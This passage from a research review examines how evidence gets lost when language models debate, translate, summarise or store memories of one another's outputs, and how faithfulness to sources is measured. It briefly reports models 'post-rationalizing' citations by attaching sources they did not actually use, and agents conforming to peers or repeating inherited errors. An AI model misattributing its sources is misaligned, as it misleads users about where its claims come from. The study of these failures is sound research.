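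In Shin's experiments, EGSR was less accurate than a single direct answer. He tested GPT-4o on 300 claims from SciFact, a benchmark that pairs scientific claims with abstracts. The direct answer gave the right verdict for 58.8% of the claims and EGSR for 48.2%, although their support scores were almost the same, at 0.349 and 0.343. Shin acknowledges that support from the evidence does not ensure correctness, and that EGSR cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. The support score can also fall when a text gains information, because it is an average over the text's statements. Adding a supported statement lowers the score if the new statement scores below the average of the others.

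### Human groups that only talk

Social scientists have studied the same contrast in groups of people. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described how a committee might reach agreement by pooling its members' opinions, which could be whole probability distributions or single estimates. In the standard version, agent i has an opinion x_i(t) at time t and replaces it with a weighted average of everyone's opinions:

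x_i(t+1) = Σ_j A_ij x_j(t)

A_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. Each agent's weights add up to one and never change, and no new information arrives.

Wolitzky (2022) works through an example with three agents in *The DeGroot Learning Model*. Agent 1 weighs all three opinions equally, agent 2 splits its weight between itself and agent 1, and agent 3 gives three quarters to itself and one quarter to agent 2. Each opinion could be an agent's probability that the study of compound K used mice.

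| Time | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one step | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| After two steps | 5/18 | 5/12 | 1/8 |
| In the long run | 3/11 | 3/11 | 3/11 |

The final value is a weighted average of the opening opinions, with fixed weights: 3/11 for agent 1 and 4/11 for each of the others. From these opening opinions, the group settles on 3/11 whichever species the study used.

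For the agents to agree, a chain of influence must lead from every agent to every other, and the weights must not make opinions cycle. For example, if agent 1 listened only to agents 2 and 3, and they listened only to agent 1, the opinions 1, 0, 0 would become 0, 1, 1, then 1, 0, 0 again, and so on. In a connected group, opinions cannot cycle if at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion.

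Shin cites DeGroot as a forerunner of his closed-system theorem because the consensus depends on initial opinions rather than outside truth. That is right about the discussion itself, but the initial opinions may already reflect the truth. Wolitzky shows that if they are independent, unbiased estimates, the consensus approaches the true value as the group grows exactly when the influence of the most influential member shrinks to zero. Every member can then finish much better informed than at the start, just as a single answer can gain information in a closed round of debate. Copies of one model fit the independence assumption poorly, so adding more copies need not bring the consensus closer to the truth.

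### Groups that also receive fresh signals

Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian social learning*, let agents keep observing the world while they talk. Agent i assigns the probability μ_{i,t}(θ) to each possible state of the world θ. In every period it receives a private signal ω, updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and averages the result with its neighbours' previous beliefs:

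μ_{i,t+1}(θ) = a_ii μ_{i,t}(θ) ℓ_i(ω | θ) / m_{i,t}(ω) + Σ_j a_ij μ_{j,t}(θ)

Here ℓ_i(ω | θ) is the probability of the signal if θ is the true state, and m_{i,t}(ω) is the probability the agent assigned to the signal before seeing it. The sum runs over the neighbours, and the weights again add up to one. If an agent is undecided between mice and people, a signal for mice that is right 90% of the time moves its belief in mice to 0.9 by Bayes' rule. If it gives half its weight to an undecided neighbour, its belief ends at 0.7. When no informative signals arrive, the rule reduces to DeGroot's.

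All agents' beliefs in the true state approach certainty, with probability one, under four conditions:

- A chain of influence leads from every agent to every other.
- Every agent gives some weight to its own signals.
- At least one agent starts with a positive probability for the true state.
- No false state looks the same as the true one to all the agents.

The agents can learn the truth without knowing who is well informed, even if the most persuasive ones have the worst signals. In one example, seven agents in a ring each hear one neighbour and have signals that can rule out only one of seven false states, yet all seven learn the truth. An earlier proof also required a signal more probable under the truth than under any alternative. Molavi and Jadbabaie (2011), in *On Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, removed that requirement. They give a case in which no single coin toss favours the true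 state over both false states, but the sequence heads, tails, tails does.

Two of the failures that Jadbabaie and colleagues describe have counterparts in model discussions. In the first, agent 1 sees perfectly revealing signals but also listens to agent 2, who learns nothing and never listens to agent 1. If agent 1 gives half its weight to a permanently undecided agent 2, agent 1's belief in the false state stays at 25%. Alone, agent 1 would have known the truth after one observation. A model that re-reads the abstract in every round could be kept from the right answer in the same way by a peer that can't see the abstract and never revises its view.

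In the second failure, each of two agents sees a fair coin toss in every period. In one state of the world their tosses always match, and in the other they always differ. Comparing a single pair of tosses would reveal the state, but the agents exchange only beliefs, and neither can learn anything about the state from its own tosses. Two models that each hold one of two passages face the same problem if the answer depends on combining the passages and they share only their verdicts.

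These agents have no transcript and treat their neighbours' current beliefs as a sufficient summary of everything that came before, an assumption that *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2018) calls "imperfect recall". The usual alternative, according to *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026), is a fully Bayesian agent that takes account of all its signals and the entire history of its neighbours' beliefs. Agents with imperfect recall still reach the truth because their beliefs carry earlier signals forward and new signals keep arriving. However, the 2012 result does not establish how fast this happens, and a debate among models usually lasts only a few rounds.

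Systematic misreading of evidence is a threat to human groups too. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Imperfect Private Signal Structure* (2019) models agents who are mistaken about how their signals relate to the truth. Agents it calls "conservative" move the group towards the right answer, while "radical" and "negative" agents can prevent the group from learning. The paper recommends avoiding overconfidence.

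The comparison with language models is limited because the signals in Jadbabaie and colleagues' model are independent over time. Rereading an abstract can provide new signals about what it says, to the extent that reading errors are independent. But the abstract remains one signal about whether compound K lowers blood pressure in people, however often the language models read it. A second signal would have to come from another study.

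## How is faithfulness to evidence measured?

Mutual information is easy to calculate for an invented set of abstracts about mice and people, but Shin calls estimating it directly for real model output an open problem. Researchers therefore use substitutes, most often checking whether the source supports what a model wrote.

### The Supported Faithfulness Score

Shin's Supported Faithfulness Score (SFS) starts by splitting a piece of reasoning into atomic claims, each of which states one thing that a reader can check on its own. GPT-4o does the splitting. A program then compares each claim c with each passage e in the evidence set and calculates two numbers. The first, sim(c, e), is a cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two sentences have nearly the same wording and meaning. The second, verified(c, e), is 1 if a small entailment model judges that the passage implies the claim, and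 0 otherwise. A claim's score is the best product that any single passage gives it:

s_i = max over e in E of sim(c_i, e) × verified(c_i, e)

SFS is the plain average of these scores over all the claims in the text.

Suppose a model writes that compound K lowered blood pressure in mice, that the doses were high, and that the compound therefore works in people. The only evidence passage is the abstract's main sentence. The similarities below are invented.

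| Claim | Similarity | Entailed? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound K lowered blood pressure in mice | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| The doses of compound K were high | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Compound K lowers blood pressure in people | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The text's SFS is (0.90 + 0.60 + 0) / 3 = 0.50. Deleting the unsupported third claim raises it to 0.75, as it should. But because SFS doesn't penalize omissions, deleting the second claim as well raises it to 0.90, even though the text no longer mentions the dose.

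Because of the multiplication, SFS is not the percentage of claims that the source supports. A supported claim in different wording might score 0.6, and only a near-copy scores close to 1. A claim that follows from two passages together, but from neither alone, scores 0. A sensible warning such as "the abstract reports nothing about people" would probably score 0 too, since a passage seldom implies statements about what it omits.

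A more serious gap appears in the running example, where "compound K lowered blood pressure in mice at high doses" implies "compound K lowered blood pressure at high doses", so the shorter sentence passes the entailment check and keeps most of its similarity. The species could therefore disappear from the discussion between the opening answers and round 2 with hardly any change in SFS. A strict check should reject round 3's general statement that high doses lower blood pressure, but a small entailment model could easily accept it because it differs from the original sentence only in tense and a missing qualifier.

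Some measures account for omissions. Shin also reports the share of the supplied passages that a text cites, although with a single abstract that share stays at 100% however much of the abstract the text leaves out. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) weights faithfulness by recall, the share of the relevant content that a text includes, so someone must first decide which details are key. A fully supported summary with one of two key details would get 0.5 instead of 1.

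### Why SFS is not mutual information

SFS applies to one text and one evidence set, whereas mutual information applies to a whole collection. Suppose every abstract in a collection opens with "High blood pressure is common." A model that writes only that sentence gets an SFS close to 1 every time, but its output is the same for every abstract, so the mutual information is zero. The model that always swaps mice and people gives full information about species, but every claim it makes about species has an SFS of zero.

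A bare verdict scores near zero because it contains no claims to check. Shin ran a majority-vote debate whose output was a verdict of about 30 characters, and the mean score was 0.006. The debaters may have written well-supported reasons that were discarded in the vote.

### Shin's checks on the score

Shin tested whether SFS depends on arbitrary design choices. Three similarity measures ranked eight protocols in almost the same order, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 1.00. The ranking also held at entailment thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9. Text length had almost no correlation with the score across 13,630 texts.

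The splitting step was less stable. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each split the same 150 texts, and their lists of claims had an average overlap of 0.49, where 1 would mean identical lists. The scores based on each model's claims still put the protocols in the same order, which Shin reports as a perfect rank correlation. However, this check covered only three protocols: direct answers, one form of debate, and EGSR. Two random rankings of three items match one time in six, and direct answers and EGSR were nearly tied in the main experiment. Debate came last with both splitters, which is probably the informative part of the result.

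He also compared pairs of texts that reached the same verdict on the same claim by different protocols. In 70% of the pairs, the SFS values differed by more than 0.05. SFS is therefore not the same as accuracy, but a score with a lot of random noise would also pass this check.

Like SFS, FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a text into atomic facts, but it measures factual precision and usually checks the facts against Wikipedia. The two scores had a correlation of 0.61 in Shin's trials, but they ranked debate and direct answers in opposite orders. Debate scored 0.59 on FActScore and direct answers scored 0.32, while on SFS debate scored 0.213 and direct answers scored 0.349. Shin writes that FActScore also ranks debate above EGSR, but he gives no FActScore figure for EGSR.

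He attributes the reversal to debate producing fluent statements that are each true but have no basis in the supplied evidence. This fits the difference between factuality and faithfulness. In the running example, a debater might replace the finding in mice with a correct textbook statement about blood pressure, which would raise FActScore and lower SFS. The reversal shows that the two scores are not interchangeable, but showing that SFS is right about faithfulness would take a third source of judgement.

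### Can human raters settle it?

Human judgement is the usual third source. Shin had ten people rate 30 Korean items based on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark built from Wikipedia. Shin also had three people rate 200 SciFact items in English. The raters scored each piece of reasoning from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and marked whether it contained an unsupported claim.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters beyond what chance would produce:

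κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the observed rate of agreement, and P_e is the rate expected by chance. In the English group they were 0.222 and 0.217, which gives a kappa of about 0.006. The highest kappa for the five-point rating in either group was 0.018. All three English raters gave the same rating to only 4.5% of items, and their ratings differed by at least three points on a quarter of the items. One Korean-group rater marked every item as containing an unsupported claim, while another marked 5%.

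Two people took part in both groups. One person's average rating rose by 0.80 points from the Korean items to the English ones, and the other's fell by 1.40. The items, subject matter and language all changed, so this was not a repeat of the same test, though Shin treats the result as a failure of test-retest reliability. Still, a difference in text quality between the groups can't explain both shifts, because they went in opposite directions.

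Shin preregistered the prediction that SFS would correlate with human ratings above 0.70. After seeing the disagreement, he declined to calculate the correlation. He has a point that the test had become uninformative. If kappa roughly indicates the reliability of one rater, the average of ten raters with a kappa of 0.018 would correlate at only about 0.4 with even a perfect measure of faithfulness, so a low correlation would not have counted against SFS.

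But it doesn't count in favour of SFS either, and the score remains unvalidated. Shin argues that SFS is a better anchor than people because its rankings are more stable, but a count of the commas in each text would be perfectly stable too. On the yes-or-no question, pairs of English raters reached kappas between 0.146 and 0.583, so comparing SFS with those 200 sets of answers, which he already had, would have been a better check. Texts with deliberately planted unsupported claims would have tested SFS without any raters.

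Raters can reach high agreement. In *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026), three medically trained people rated how closely 50 pairs of model explanations matched, using a five-point scale with a written description of each point. The rank correlations between raters ranged from 0.93 to 0.99, and no two ratings of the same pair differed by more than one point. Comparing two explanations is easier than checking one against its evidence, and most of the ratings were near the top of the scale. Still, the result suggests that the low agreement in Shin's study came partly from his raters and instructions, and he leaves open the possibility that experts or clearer criteria would improve agreement.

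Shin also tried language models as judges. On 15 items where his theory predicted unfaithful reasoning, the human group identified none and six models identified an average of six. The test can't confirm the theory, because the theory supplied the right answers. He also reports no false-alarm rate, and a judge that called every item unfaithful would have scored 15 out of 15.

### Changing the evidence to see whether the answer changes

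A support score is the same whether a model took a statement from the source or learned it in training. Causal tests address this by altering the source and running the model again. For compound K, a tester could change "in mice" to "in people" and see whether the answer changes to match.

*EviScope* (2026) measures faithfulness using four versions of the evidence for each question. When the supporting passage is present, a system should answer and cite it. It should give the same answer when irrelevant passages surround the support, decline to answer when the support is missing, and report a conflict when a contradictory source appears. More elaborate instructions about how to act on evidence did not reliably help, and a simpler prompt worked better on both of the locally run open models. A stronger commercial model missed fewer conflicts, but still missed some.

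Removal tests need care because a model may have more than one source for an answer. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) deleted the documents that a model had cited and found that performance dropped sharply. This is good evidence that the cited documents mattered overall, but not that each one did. If an answer stays the same after the deletion, it could have come from memory or from another passage. Tang and colleagues therefore credit retrieval with a correct answer only if the model could not have answered correctly without the evidence and supplying the evidence changed its answer.

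*RAG-Stress* (2026) tests models on questions they already answer correctly from memory. It edits one assertion in the evidence to support a specific wrong answer, then records whether the model adopts that answer. In one case, the right answer was "Tomb Raider" and the edited passage supported "Uncharted". The model kept "Tomb Raider" under loose instructions but switched to "Uncharted" under strict ones. So keeping the original answer doesn't prove that a model ignored the passage. It may have used the passage but given its own knowledge more weight, as the instructions allowed.

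A change in the answer doesn't show that the stated reasons are faithful, either. A model could change its verdict because of the edit and still describe the study wrongly.

### Citations to sources the model did not rely on

Many citations fail the simpler test of whether the source supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated research reports from 14 models and found that links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three qualities measured.

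A correct citation may still misrepresent where a statement came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped to cause it. They call it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from memory and then attaches a document that seems to fit.

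To test whether Command R+, a 2024 model designed for retrieval, cites documents for the evidence they contain, researchers took short phrases from its answers and appended them to other documents. Adding a phrase such as "Emperor penguin", with no facts around it, should not lead the model to cite a document. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited.

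Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and added a control run without the planted words. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker, citing an article on Ledger. They copied "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model then gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

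For relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. It never moved in the control run. These rates are far below 57%, but the model and prompt were different, and Khan and Bhuyan also counted answers that did not repeat the planted phrase. They also tested three existing search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. The study was large enough to detect an improvement of about seven percentage points, but none of the agents cited more faithfully.

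The control shows that the planted words caused the citation to move, but not why. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage did contain those words, so a model told to answer from the passages might cite it because it was following that instruction. They did not check cases by hand to see how often this applied. The test also does not show where the answer came from. The model may have used the Ledger article and then chosen the wrong label, or it may have answered from memory even when the citation did not move.

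### Agreement in reasoning

Wang and Yang measure whether models that agree on an answer also agree on the reasons. Their example is three models that all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give three incompatible accounts of how it works. Their measure, Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment (CARA), covers only the models that voted for the winning answer. It splits each explanation into steps and compares every step with every step of another model's explanation. A pair of steps scores −1 if an entailment model puts the probability of a contradiction above 0.7. Otherwise, its score is the steps' cosine similarity. Each step keeps its highest score. CARA averages these scores in both directions and over all pairs of models, then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

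They also report a contradiction rate. The published formula counts a step as a contradiction only if it conflicts with every step of the other explanation, so a conflict with just one step can go uncounted.

Three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answered about 500 questions from each of two medical benchmarks, before and after one round of debate.

| | Contradictions before | Contradictions after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
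|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 10.4% | 3.5% | 0.801 | 0.787 |
| MedThink-Bench | 14.4% | 5.4% | 0.801 | 0.769 |

After debate, the models' explanations contradicted one another less but also had less in common, a combination Wang and Yang call the consistency illusion. Accuracy barely changed. Similarity fell only slightly, and on MedQA the overall CARA score did not differ significantly from that of models that voted without debating.

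The fall in contradictions is less certain. After debate, no two models agreed on about 15% of the questions, which CARA excludes. If all of these counted as complete contradictions, the contradiction rate would be higher after debate than under independent voting. The lower overall CARA score holds up even under the worst assumption about the excluded questions. The human ratings described earlier had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with CARA, but the 50 pairs covered a narrow range of scores, which limits the possible correlation.

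Another of their results is more direct evidence of lost content. Experts had listed the reasoning points that a good answer to each MedThink-Bench question should contain. The debaters' explanations covered 87.4% of these points before debate and 80.2% after it, compared with 88.8% for the independent voters.

Wang and Yang then required debaters to attach a named medical fact to each claim and to say whether they agreed with particular claims by the others. Similarity rose to about 0.91 on both benchmarks, and coverage after debate was 85.6%. But the models supplied the facts from memory, so the system was still closed, and debaters could agree on a fact that none of them had checked.

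### Detecting loss from one round to the next

If the three models discussing compound K all dropped "in mice" and ended with the same verdict in the same words, the measures would give different results.

| Measure | Likely result when "in mice" disappears | Other reasons for a change |
|---|---|---|
| SFS | Little change, or a rise | Falls if models paraphrase the source or add unsupported claims |
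| Coverage of a list of key points | Falls, if the list includes the species | Depends on who wrote the list |
| CARA | Rises, because the explanations now match | Needs no source, so it can rise around a shared mistake |
| Causal test of the verdict | No change, if the verdict is "supported" for either species | Varies with the instructions and the model's memory |

A causal test is more informative if it covers the reasons as well as the verdict. A tester could write two versions of the abstract, one about mice and one about people, and run the whole discussion many times on each. A reader who sees only the outputs of round t then guesses which version the models started from. If the guesses are right 90% of the time for both versions, they contain 0.53 bits of information about the species. The outputs must contain at least as much, by the data processing inequality, because the reader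 saw nothing else. If the success rate fell to 60% by round 3, the guesses would contain only 0.03 bits.

That would be a lower limit on mutual information for one detail, and the tester would not have to estimate it for the whole abstract. A low figure could also mean that the reader missed a clue, so the tester would need a capable reader before concluding that the discussion had lost the species. The test covers only the details that someone thought to vary beforehand.

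## How much evidence is lost when models rewrite model outputs?

In experiments on closed systems, the loss ranges from about a fifth of the important facts after three rounds of discussion to nearly every checkable statement after ten rounds of translation. The cause of the loss also matters. If "in mice" disappears from the discussion of compound K, the phrase may be missing from all the current texts, a model may have read it but gone along with its peers, or a model may have failed to find or use it in a stored record. Showing the abstract again supplies missing text, but it may do little about conformity or careless reading.

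### Chains of translation

The simplest closed system is a single text that models rewrite repeatedly. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. The texts were 150 news articles, 150 book summaries and 150 film-script extracts, each 100 to 200 words long. Every pass started from the latest English version, so a lost detail could return only if a model happened to guess it.

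Repeated translation through Thai kept the number 50,000 in one article but changed the currency and the events. The original described a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. In the version after ten passes, a bus had been fined $50,000 because a rock fell from it. After 100 passes, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for colliding with a rock.

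Mohamed and colleagues used FActScore with the original text in place of Wikipedia, so here it measures faithfulness to that text. Like SFS, this score does not penalize omissions, so it could understate the total loss.

French, German and Dutch caused the least distortion, and Thai caused the most. When each pass went through both French and Thai, with two models taking random turns, the original supported 6.3% of the claims after ten passes and 4% after 100. Adding Chinese and German lowered the ten-pass figure to 5.4%. The paper concludes that more complex chains can distort more, but the longer chain also has five translations per pass instead of three, which could explain the difference regardless of the languages. Mixing models had no consistent effect. With French, a mixed chain did slightly worse than either model alone, while with Thai it fell between the two.

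Factual support also fell without translation. When models rephrased 30 of the articles in English, under instructions to preserve the full meaning, support kept falling through all 100 passes.

The loss slowed when a stricter prompt told the model not to add, omit or change any detail. It also slowed when the sampling temperature was close to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely wording almost every time. When text was translated into French and back at that temperature, the score dipped slightly in the first two passes and then held steady, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. The text probably soon reaches a wording that comes back from French unchanged, after which further passes do no harm. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how stronger models would perform.

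### Facts that drop out of a discussion

Losses in a translation chain come from rewriting alone, because there are no peers to influence the model. In a discussion, each model also reads other models' text. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced individual facts through discussions of 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories on contested issues. GPT-5 split each background text into 12 to 16 short facts on average and marked about eight of them as critical, meaning that leaving one out could change how someone judges the issue.

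Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned yes-or-no stance, and wrote an opening post that mentioned all its facts. In the next three rounds, its prompt contained the question, its own last post and the posts it had received. The prompt also included an instruction to keep facts and details as far as possible, but it did not list the facts again. This makes the setup a closed system, similar to the one in Shin's theorem.

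After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts the posts still expressed. A partly expressed fact did not count, so this test, unlike SFS, would detect if a post dropped "in mice". The table shows the share of critical facts from the news stories that at least one agent still mentioned when every agent read all the others' posts.

| Model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
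| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 73% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 92% | 80% | 72% |

The three models kept 47%, 77% and 78% of the critical facts in the moral dilemmas through all three rounds. Some of the gap between models may reflect how briefly each one tends to write. When asked to describe news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 averaged 87 words, Qwen 133 and Gemini 146.

Wan and colleagues also report much larger losses for individual agents, from 61 to 85 percentage points, but that measure exaggerates forgetting. It divides the facts an agent kept by all the facts in either its original set or its latest post. An agent that keeps all four of its own facts and learns four more from its peers would score only 50%.

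The facts that disappeared were more specific than those that survived. GPT-5 also judged whether the surviving facts, taken together, would seriously mislead a reader about the original case, which they could do even if each one was true. The share of misleading sets rose from 34% after round 1 to 58% after round 3 for the news stories, and from 31% to 65% for the dilemmas.

Rewriting alone accounts for a substantial loss. In a control run, GPT-4.1 agents revised their own posts three times without reading anyone else's, and the news discussions lost 19 percentage points of critical facts, compared with 68 points in full discussion.

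Conformity may not explain the larger loss of facts in discussions, because an agent in a discussion also has to fit several posts into one paragraph. The agents' stances did converge, and minority positions tended to disappear along with the facts. But when the prompt told agents to be stubborn, their stances stayed much more varied while the facts disappeared at nearly the same rate. This suggests that pressure to agree on a verdict was not the main reason for the missing facts. The experiment does not rule out that stubborn agents still copied their peers' wording or choice of topics.

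A team of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen agents retained 60% of the critical facts in the news stories, while a team of three GPT versions retained 36%. This improvement could come mostly from including models that shorten the text less, rather than from mixing itself. The three single-model teams in the table average 56%, and the Gemini and Qwen teams each retained more than the mixed team.

A separate test used clear-cut dilemmas that a single model judged correctly from the full text. The group's final vote was wrong in 19% of cases. Lost facts may have contributed to these errors, but the agents also started with only part of the evidence.

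### Going along with the group

Conformity is easier to study when the task has no separate source whose content could be lost. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, gave teams of ten identical small models difficult mathematics problems and multiple-choice exam questions. In one condition, each agent read its nine peers' answers and shortened reasons before revising. In another, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third, it read peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone makes answers worse.

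In all six combinations of model and test, the ten agents scored higher after revising alone than after debating, although for Llama 3.1 8B the differences could be due to chance. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens. On the exam questions, the Qwen2.5 7B agents tended to conform, adopting the previous round's most common answer 86% of the time. Agreement reached 90% in debate, compared with 82% when they worked alone, but accuracy was lower in debate, at 61% compared with 67%.

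Ministral 3 8B failed differently on the mathematics problems. Its agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning, yet agreement within the team fell. Accuracy was 48% when agents revised alone, 31% when they read unrelated reasoning and 21% in debate. So 17 of the roughly 27 points lost in debate were also lost when the added text had nothing to do with the problem. Peer text can apparently disrupt a weak model's reasoning without moving it toward the peers' answers. Wan and colleagues' experiment lacks this kind of control, which would help to show how much of their loss came from having more to read.

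*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents that started out right but in the minority changed the group's final answer. Across six sets of questions, they changed it in 5.8% of debates and failed to change it in 13.5%. On ethical questions, the figures were 1.9% and 28.8%.

This is a poor record, but a vote on the opening answers would have overruled all of these minorities. In the same data, an initially wrong majority became correct in 20.7% of debates and an initially correct one became wrong in 3.6%, so discussion improved on the opening majority overall. Some of these groups had calculators or retrieved text, so the improvement may not be due to discussion alone.

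A second round of debate may add little if every debater has the same evidence. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three GPT-5.5 Chat agents acted as a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert. All three read the same claim and evidence and judged whether the evidence supported the claim. They then read one another's arguments and judged again. The median distance between a second-round argument and the content of the first round was 0.068 on a measure of difference in meaning, where zero means no difference. This suggests a lot of repetition, although adding a qualifier such as "in mice" to a sentence would also change the distance very little.

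Across six benchmarks, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 percentage points above a single judge's to 4.4 points below it. But the single judge was GPT-5 mini, a different model, so these differences are not the effect of debate. When Ji replaced GPT-5 mini with a reasoning model on the benchmark with the largest gain, that gain became a 1.3-point loss.

The advocate and domain expert agents tended to fail on the same items, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.93 depending on the benchmark. They had lost no evidence, but they often misread it in the same way, and a third agent could not reliably outvote them.

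### Messages that omit the deciding detail

Evidence can also fail to reach a group because whoever has it never sends it. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, built artificial tasks in which they could calculate the best possible answer from any set of messages. In their opening example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the company delivered. As with the paired coin tosses earlier, the agents can settle whether the connectors match by exchanging these facts but not by exchanging beliefs, because each agent can only report a 50% chance of a match.

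Chu and Shen measure the loss from exchanging only probabilities as

I(Y; U | S, P),

where Y is the right answer, U is the agents' private evidence, S is what they all know already, and P is their probability reports. For the connectors, this equals one full bit. It has the same form as the loss in Ao and colleagues' theorem, with the reports in place of the message. In nine versions of a task with noisy sensors, the performance that Qwen3.5 27B lost stayed within 0.03 bits of the formula. This is unusually direct evidence that an information-theoretic loss can predict how much worse a language model will do.

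In a harder version of the connector task, groups that pooled probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right, while a model that received the underlying specifications got all 60.

Sometimes the sender cannot know what the receiver needs. In another task, one agent held a manual with 16 or 64 entries and its partner knew which entry was needed. When a fixed rule that ignored the query sent as many entries as fitted into 64 tokens, the final answer was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the partner sent the query first, all 100 answers were right. Compressing the manual so that every entry fitted into 64 tokens worked equally well, and the model answered all 50 test questions correctly. A model that summarizes the abstract before anyone has asked about species may not have room for every detail, and could reasonably leave out the mice.

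Qwen3.5 27B made some errors even when no text was lost. Given a compressed message that contained all 1,024 entries of a larger manual, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. With more room to reason about the same message, it answered all 25 correctly.

### When a bad note is worse than no note

Agents face the same difficulty with memory, because they write notes before they know what they will need. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether a model can correct an old mistake using only a short note from an earlier session. In one problem, someone buys seven notebooks at $4 each and nine pens at $2 each, for a total of $46. Kwon planted a false subtotal of $27 for the pens, so the model settled on a total of $55. In a new session, the model received a note and a message that the subtotal for the pens was wrong.

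By design, no model can work out the right answer from a note that gives only the $55 total, because the prices are gone. Kwon wanted to know how models behave with such a note compared with an empty one, which is equally useless for the calculation.

When the note was empty, the models declined to answer. When it contained the old total, four of the eight models sometimes gave a wrong answer instead. Their rate of wrong answers rose by 17 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 39 for a Qwen model, 57 for Grok 4.3 and 83 for a DeepSeek model. The four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both cases. So the paper's subtitle, "A Lossy Memory Is Worse Than an Empty One", holds for half the models when they can answer freely.

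The result changed when the model had to enter a number in a form, as many software tools require.

| Model | Wrong answers in free text, with the old total in the note | Old total repeated when a number was compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 49% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 85% |

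When the models were given an empty note and the same form, none produced the old total. Most of their forced guesses were still wrong, but they were arbitrary. An inherited error is more dangerous because several later steps can repeat it and appear to confirm one another.

Kwon also tested Llama with the whole conversation kept in its context. A general request to recheck the work fixed 42% of the errors after one further turn, but only 4% after eight. Naming the faulty subtotal fixed 79% after one turn and 50% after eight. The prices were available throughout, so the obstacle here was the model's tendency to repeat its earlier answer.

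### How memories drift

Kwon wrote the misleading notes deliberately, but *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) examined notes that models wrote for themselves from long conversations. In one conversation, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends. The model wrote that she was actively building the academy and that her friends supported the project, though the conversation established neither claim. For compound K, the same kind of error would turn "the researchers hope to run a trial in people" into "the researchers are testing it in people".

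Liu and Zhao followed memories through repeated rounds in which a model merged and rewrote them. They counted changes in when an event was said to have happened and in whether it was described as planned, uncertain or real.

| Model | Drift in time, first extraction | Drift in time, round 4 | Drift in certainty, first extraction | Drift in certainty, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8% | 70% | 16% | 78% |
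| Qwen3 30B | 7% | 91% | 12% | 93% |

These figures are very high, but they do not isolate the effect of rewriting, because the mix of memories, the writing model's settings and the number of sources per memory also varied between rounds. The pattern still resembles the one in the translation chains, where the subject of a sentence often survived longer than the details that determined its meaning.

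Liu and Zhao also gave a model either a correct memory, a distorted one or none, and asked questions that depended on it. Distorted memories raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and missing memories raised it by 93 to 99.5. The slightly worse result for missing memories does not contradict Kwon, because a model without the memory can hardly answer such questions correctly, and a failure rate counts "I don't know" much like a confident mistake. The advantage Kwon found for the empty note depends entirely on the difference between those two responses.

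### Keeping the source

The clearest evidence for keeping source records comes from another version of Kwon's notes, which listed the items and prices instead of the old total under the same size limit. With this version, Llama and Grok recovered the right answer in 99% to 100% of cases, compared with none for the note with the total. Padding the note with the total with neutral text until it was at least as long did not help, so the benefit came from the source records, not the extra words. Keeping both the prices and the old total lowered Llama's success to 95%, but did not lower Claude Sonnet's or Opus's.

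Kwon assembled those notes by hand. When a model wrote them with a one-line instruction to keep the source, the recovery rate was 49% to 88% for a weak model and 100% for a frontier model. On τ-bench, a benchmark of agents that carry out tasks with software tools, models recovered the right action in at most 14% of cases from notes without the source and in 60% to 100% from notes with it.

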